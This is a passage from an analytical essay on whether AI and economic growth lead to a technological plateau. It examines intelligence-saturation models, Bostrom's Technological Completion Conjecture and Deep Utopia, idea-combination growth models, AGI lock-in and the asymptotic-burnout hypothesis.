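Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates would remove it. Switching to a logarithmic scale, however, would not remove a true singularity in AI capability, because if a measure goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

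METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests perfectly, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might do much harder tasks with less computing power. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an AI system that can fully automate coding.

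An infinite time horizon wouldn't necessarily produce an intelligence explosion either. Ord points out that a time horizon measures how long AI systems can work, while singular growth depends on how quickly they can complete each round of improvement. A system that could work for a thousand years without a mistake might still need three months to train its successor.

### Whether physical inputs set a lower ceiling

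AI could become far more capable without having much effect on the physical world. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of a baseball batter. A better brain would predict the ball's path more accurately, but arms can move only so fast. He argues that most production is similar, because clever plans can't replace the steel in a car. If physical inputs stay fixed, each addition to intelligence helps less than the one before.

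With the economist Ioana Marinescu, he turned this into a model. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, used the same kind of formula that Hanson used to combine growth modes:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is economic output, P is physical input, I is intelligence, τ is the weight on physical input, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, so output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ)P. With the paper's main values, τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67, the ceiling is about 11 times P.

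If physical inputs receive a share s of today's income, unlimited intelligence can multiply today's output by at most s^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Physical share of 20% | Physical share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 times | 2 times |
| −0.67 | 11 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.1 | 10 million times | 1,000 times |

The table covers the three values of ρ that Kording and Marinescu tried, with ceilings ranging from a doubling of output to growth larger than anything since the invention of farming. Nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu took −0.67 from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing, and they chose τ to illustrate a pattern in wages. If ρ is above zero, output has no ceiling.

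Their other evidence is suggestive at best. They cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. That is reason to doubt that IQ differences between people decide who succeeds, but it is weak evidence about systems far beyond the human range. They also cite a 2024 survey in which generative AI saved American workers about 1.4% of their time on average. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the survey is a poor guide to what intelligence could eventually do.

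A more serious problem is that the ceiling depends on physical input staying fixed. AI could help build more machines, and the model leaves out robots that replace physical workers on a large scale. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge this but expect robots to improve slowly. They cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, a halving every 13 years. By comparison, the price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months.

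More recent evidence about robots is mixed. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* describes steady but slow growth in robotic arms, with about 570,000 made each year. But Chinese manufacturers now sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. A reader of Kording's essay objected that a lack of intelligence may hold robots back more than hardware does. If so, better AI would remove much of the bottleneck Kording describes.

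Other writers have estimated how fast physical production could grow if AI did all the thinking. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using current physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that an economy with free labour would take about a year to produce a second copy of itself. It bases this estimate on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

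Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview about the same estimate, argues that annual doubling is possible even with heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. This seems too confident for the early years. The tables describe industries that already exist and depend on people, and someone would have to design and build the first robots to replace those people. But even an inexact estimate weakens Kording's conclusion, since physical production that doubled every five years would still grow more than fourfold in little over a decade.

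In Kording and Marinescu's formula, the ceiling on output is proportional to P, so if P doubles every year, the ceiling does too. Physical inputs then limit the economy's growth rate but not its eventual size. With abundant intelligence, output would grow at the same rate as the stock of factories and robots. At one doubling a year, energy use would reach the 3,000-fold limit for solar power on Earth in about 12 years and the Sun's entire output in about 44.

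Kording's argument is therefore strongest for an explosion in software alone. At one doubling a month, software would reach its estimated ceiling in less than four years. Even if yearly doublings of physical production began at the same moment, production would have grown only about twelvefold by then. AI could stop getting smarter decades before the physical economy stopped growing.

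## The technological maximum and whether life there would be uniform

Even if AI and the physical economy stopped growing at different times, every field might eventually run out of important things to invent. The plateau view's fourth premise is that reaching this technological maximum fixes the general conditions of life. Whether it does depends on what a civilisation at the maximum could do and how much choice its people would have about doing it.

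### The Technological Completion Conjecture

The main argument for expecting technology to reach its maximum is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if research and development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and several technologies may provide it. A civilisation with aeroplanes has this capability even if it never builds a fast airship. So the conjecture doesn't require anyone to invent every possible machine, and it covers only capabilities that are "important" and "basic".

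A technology is possible, in Bostrom's sense, if it is consistent with physical laws and the available materials. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation without faster-than-light ships can still be at the maximum. The conjecture applies only if research doesn't effectively stop, so a plateau below the maximum, such as Jones's Empty Planet, wouldn't make it false.

Bostrom thinks short-term research choices affect when people get a capability but not whether they get it. If everyone neglects a field, people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose a project would cost $1 trillion today and its cost halves every 50 years. After 1,000 years it would cost about $1 million, which a single enthusiast might pay.

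He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never reach it. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could and research continues in other fields. A permanent worldwide ban on one kind of weapon would be an example. Such a ban would be hard to keep because developing the weapon would get cheaper and easier, so the ban would have to stop more and more people.

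Bostrom recommends "theoretical applied science", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for a method of judging what is possible before anyone can build it. Researchers describe a physical system and use established physical laws and computer simulations to work out how it would behave. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky reasoned this way when he calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach orbit, 54 years before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Lloyd derived his limits on computing by similar reasoning.

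Bostrom accepts that the method won't always give a clear yes or no. It also works only for capabilities somebody has thought of. Nobody in 1850 could have asked whether people would someday edit genes, because nobody knew what genes were. The method can show that the maximum includes certain capabilities, but it can't identify all of them.

### Life in *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a civilisation that has developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. Nobody needs human labour for any practical purpose, and human nature has become "fully malleable". A Goodreads review quotes the book's definition of technological maturity, which requires control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". Because control only has to be close to the maximum, a mature civilisation could still be making small discoveries.

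Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* mentions two of the book's examples: tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit their brains to give them new knowledge and skills without study. According to an article in The Independent, brain technology could also produce pleasure or satisfaction directly. Bostrom calls this kind of power over one's own body and mind "autopotency", as the newsletter *New Book Summary* reports.

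Autopotency matters for the plateau view because it would loosen a constraint that people in every past era shared. Foragers, farmers and factory workers had much the same bodies, needs and feelings, but people at the technological maximum could change these as well as their surroundings.

### Whether new ideas run out

The conjecture is easier to accept if the list of important capabilities is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of innovation seems to suggest that it isn't. In the model, people make new ideas by combining two old ones, and each success can be used in further combinations. Once people had the light bulb, for instance, they could combine it with other things to make headlights and desk lamps.

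Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. Suppose only 1% of pairs are useful and people try every new pair in each round. The table rounds down.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs nobody has tried | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
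| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

Growth is slow for several rounds and then explodes, but each test costs money. If a test cost $1 million, the entire output of the United States economy in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. Round 5 would take less than a tenth of that year's output, while round 6 would take more than seven years of output at that level. From then on, there are always more ideas than anyone can afford to test, so progress depends on how fast research budgets grow.

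Weitzman found that growth from combining ideas could settle at a steady rate, stop or go to infinity. It can go to infinity if combining ideas gets easier. If combining them gets harder and ideas matter enough to progress, growth can stop even with an endless supply of combinations.

Counting useful ideas also leaves out how much they differ in quality. A light bulb matters because it is better than a candle, not because it gives people a second source of light. In a 2021 model that Clancy describes, Jones lets quality vary. If each combination's score is drawn from a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, half of all combinations score above 0, about one in six scores above 1, and fewer than one in three million score above 5.

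If any number of ideas can go into a combination, 266 ideas give about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best of them would score about 19. Doubling the number of ideas to 532 would give about 10¹⁶⁰ combinations but raise the best score only to about 27. People could have an enormous supply of new ideas and still find very few that improved on what they had.

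Jones shows that the growing number of combinations can exactly offset the growing difficulty of beating the best one, so that progress stays exponential. This requires people to sort through all the combinations without using resources and do real research only on the promising ones. If the sorting takes resources, progress slows. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl reached a similar result in 2018 with a model in which researchers gradually lose the ability to search all the combinations. They doubt that AI could solve this problem in the long run, because the number of combinations would eventually overwhelm any AI system too.

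A civilisation could never confirm that it had reached the technological maximum by trying everything. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilisation could process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits in its entire future, which isn't enough to check every combination of 400 ideas, even at one bit per combination. It could still rule out many inventions at once, as physicists rule out every perpetual motion machine without testing each design.

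Neither model has a built-in maximum. A bell curve has no highest value, so a better combination always exists somewhere. Many real capabilities do have a limit. For example, no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work. Designs for such capabilities could keep getting better forever while the total improvement stayed finite. Mathematics has no such limit, because there is always another theorem to prove, but most new theorems probably wouldn't let people do anything important that they couldn't do before.

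The conjecture is most plausible for capabilities with known physical limits. It is vaguer for other capabilities, because people have to decide what counts as important. Mathematicians who lived for a thousand years might think their civilisation was far from the maximum after everyone else thought they had reached it.

The same distinction applies to culture. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. He suggests they could adjust what they find interesting and learn to enjoy subtler differences. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom compares life after growth ends to a "living kaleidoscope", with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns.

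Bostrom also points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself. The future could still be varied, because reaching that point could take a very long time. A system with only 400 bits of memory has about 10¹²⁰ possible states. Even if it entered a trillion new ones every second, it would take around 10¹⁰¹ years to run out.

### The same technology used differently

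Bostrom himself writes that people who have a capability may use it in different ways or not at all, so he doesn't endorse the inference that fixed technology means fixed conditions. What people do with a capability may depend on their laws and culture, individual choices, luck and the order in which they developed their technologies.

Societies with access to the same technology already use it differently. France and Germany both know how to build nuclear reactors, but France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, while Germany shut its last ones in 2023. Past eras also had a wide variety of political systems and religions.

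Technology alone doesn't determine income per head. This is a problem for one possible defence of the plateau view, that income and lifespan are what matter and both would be uniform. Two civilisations with identical technology could each capture the whole output of a star like the Sun. If one keeps its population at ten billion, each person has over 2,000 times as much power as the entire world uses now. If the other lets its population grow until each person has only 100 watts, roughly what a human body runs on, it has nearly 4 × 10²⁴ people. Each member of the first civilisation then has about 400 trillion times as much power as each member of the second.

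Without something like the population growth that held incomes down in the farming era, a fixed level of technology doesn't fix income.

The case for uniformity is a little better for lifespan, because most people want to live long and healthy lives. Life expectancy differs by only about six years between Japan and the United States, compared with about thirty between Japan and the poorest countries. If everyone could afford the best medicine, the larger gap might mostly disappear. But better medicine would also give people more to disagree about. Bostrom estimates that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Members of a community that refused the treatment for religious reasons would live less than a tenth as long as their neighbours.

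Many conditions were uniform in the past because people had no way to change them. Farmers in China and France, for example, both lost many of their children because they couldn't prevent it. At the technological maximum, people would face fewer such constraints than ever before, so the uniformity of the past is a poor guide to how similar their lives would be.

### Competition and lock-in

Competition to reproduce may also constrain what life is like at the technological maximum. Hanson argues that incomes could eventually fall back towards subsistence and that, unless some government controls reproduction everywhere, the groups that leave the most descendants will eventually make up nearly everyone. Small differences in growth would be enough. A group that starts as 1% of the population and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest would make up more than 99% of it after 10,000 years. Hanson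 doubts that partial controls would help, because they would favour whoever was best at evading them.

This is a good argument about incomes, since it brings back the mechanism that kept farmers poor, but it is a weaker argument that people would live alike. Competition has filled Earth with millions of species, all built from much the same chemistry, because there are many different ways to survive. Customs that don't affect how many descendants people have could also keep varying. And if defending a star system is far easier than attacking one, a small, rich society could keep its star indefinitely while faster-growing groups filled the empty ones.

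A government could also keep life the same by force or by law. Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors had other aims, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI with general abilities like ours could remove most of these causes. AI officials need not age or change their aims, and an institution could store exact descriptions of its values and check its officials against them. If no rival was left to overthrow it, the institution could pursue the same aims for millions or even trillions of years. They called this lock-in, and claimed only that it would be technologically feasible.

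Error correction could do much to keep a government's founding values from changing. Suppose a government keeps 21 copies of those values, compares them every day and restores any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong on a given day, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong only if at least 11 copies fail on the same day. The chance of this happening once in a trillion years is about 1 in 8 trillion.

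Random damage would therefore hardly matter. Deliberate change is a bigger threat, because someone who controls all the copies can alter them together. The original values might also be vague, so officials with identical texts could disagree about a situation nobody had foreseen. Lock-in seems feasible, but the chance of a copying error is a poor measure of how long a government would last.

A need to limit population might push societies towards a single government. Daniel Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, reports Bostrom's argument that because land is finite, people would have to control population across national borders. If one country allowed unlimited growth, its people would eventually need everyone else's land, and the countries that had limited their own growth would have gained little. A global agreement could prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it.

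Still, a locked-in order doesn't have to make people live alike. Its founders could lock in a constitution that let each community run its own affairs as long as it didn't attack the others. The constitution would stay the same for millions of years while the communities under it kept changing.

### Distance and choice

Distance makes a single way of life harder to maintain. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a question sent from one edge to the other would take about 200,000 years to get a reply. Latin took less than 2,000 years to turn into French, Spanish and Romanian. If people thought a thousand times faster than we do, waiting for a reply from even the nearest star would feel like more than 8,000 years.

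But distance only prevents societies from correcting each other's drift. If every group of settlers carried the same values and error-correcting machines, there might be little drift to correct. Whether distant settlements would grow apart therefore depends on whether lock-in happened before the settlers left.

Free choice could produce variety even within one city. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended, which is Alexander's favorite idea in the book. A mountain climber who fell there would die, because no machine would rescue them. Alexander wonders whether there could also be villages where people farm by hand and go hungry if the crop fails, or simulations in which someone lives as Napoleon with little or no memory of their earlier life. If people chose such options, foraging, farming and industrial life could coexist at the technological maximum.

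Even if few people would choose to go hungry, an uncommon way of life could become common if the people who choose it have many children. The Amish, who reject much modern technology, make up only about 0.1% of the United States population, too few to have much effect on general conditions. But their population doubles about every 20 years. If it kept doing so, there would be more Amish in 200 years than there are Americans today.

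In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson argues that *Deep Utopia* relies too much on present-day values. He says the book is about what people much like its author would want, and has little to offer those who care most about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. He is confident that future cultures will differ greatly from ours. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone at the technological maximum would choose the same comfortable life. It is less clear that cultures would keep changing after reaching the maximum, because the past changes in values on which Hanson bases his confidence happened while technology and incomes were also changing.

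### Burnout or a turn to stability

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) propose that every technological civilisation either collapses or deliberately gives up growth. They offer this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in a universe that seems to allow them. If they are right, a civilisation could enter a stable era by choice, even if it still had important things to invent.

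Their argument starts from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. Larger cities tend to have more output, patents and crime per person, so these totals grow faster than population. In simplified form, the city growth equation is

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

where N is population, and a and b depend on the resources people produce and use. If β is above 1, the first term outgrows the second once the population is large enough, and growth becomes hyperbolic. For several measures of city life β is about 1.2. A city growing in this way would run out of resources unless an innovation reset its growth.

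Each reset only delays the next crisis, and the delay is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population. With β = 1.2, a population ten times as large has 37% less time. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into something like one global city. They argue that such a civilisation would eventually need innovations faster than it could produce them, and would collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. A civilisation that understood the danger in time could put stability and wellbeing ahead of growth, which they call homeostatic awakening.

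They think that a civilisation could in principle survive forever by meeting every deadline if β is between 1 and 2, but that a β above 2 would put infinitely many deadlines in a finite time. They are right if the population grows by the same number of people in each cycle between crises, but if it doubles in each cycle, any β above 1 leads to a finite end. With β = 1.2 and a first cycle of 100 years, all the cycles would end within about 770 years of the start. This is the Zeno condition that Ord describes for AI, applied to crises instead of rounds of improvement.

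The proposal's main weakness is the step from cities to the whole world. The scaling results come mostly from comparing cities of different sizes rather than following individual cities as they grow. Cities can also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world can't do. World population growth has been slowing since 1968, even as billions of people have gone online. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis, and they list applying the city equation to a connected world among its main assumptions.

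Their examples of awakening aren't very convincing either. One is Bhutan, whose government aims at "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, though they concede it may be a special case. They also cite the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. These show that countries can cooperate to avoid a specific danger, but none required anyone to give up growth. Manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with others, and in the theory's terms, that replacement looks more like another innovation that postpones a crisis than like an awakening.

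Our failure to detect alien civilisations is weak evidence for the proposal, because there are many other possible explanations. Civilisations might be very rare. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations might be dormant, because waiting until the universe is much colder could let them do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same resources.

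Burnout and awakening would also have to be almost universal to explain the silence. If a thousand civilisations had arisen in our galaxy and each had a 99% chance of collapsing or giving up expansion, the chance of all of them doing so would be about 1 in 23,000. Wong and Bartlett answer that the barrier may be unavoidable because it comes from how civilisations grow, but this argument again depends on the city equation.

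Even if Wong and Bartlett are right, a civilisation that gave up growth might not be on a technological plateau. It could keep its population and energy use constant while improving its medicine and its understanding of the world. They leave open whether people can keep discovering new things without unlimited growth.

### One order or ten thousand settlements

Two civilisations at the same technological maximum could be organised differently. One might have a single locked-in government that gives everyone the same share of energy, the same medical care and the same laws. The other might consist of 10,000 settlements around different stars, each of which makes its own laws and sets its own population size.

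Technology has plateaued in both civilisations. The first is also fully homogeneous, since income, lifespan and law are the same everywhere and stay the same from one millennium to the next. But this uniformity depends on one government. If somebody overthrew it, everyone's life could change at once without any new invention.

Suppose half the settlements in the second civilisation are rich and half are poor, and each has a 1% chance per century of switching. The share of rich settlements would nearly always stay within about one percentage point of 50%, so an observer who looked only at averages would see an era as steady as the first civilisation's. But over 10,000 years, almost two-thirds of the settlements would have switched at least once, so the second civilisation would be a homogeneous plateau statistically but not for the people who live in it.

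The definition of a homogeneous era doesn't settle which description is right. Even a large swing in income might look small compared with the change from today's world to the technological maximum, and a last era has no later transition to compare the swing with. The pace of technological change, one general condition, would be fixed in both civilisations. People in the first could also predict their descendants' incomes and laws, while people in the second could predict little beyond their descendants' tools.
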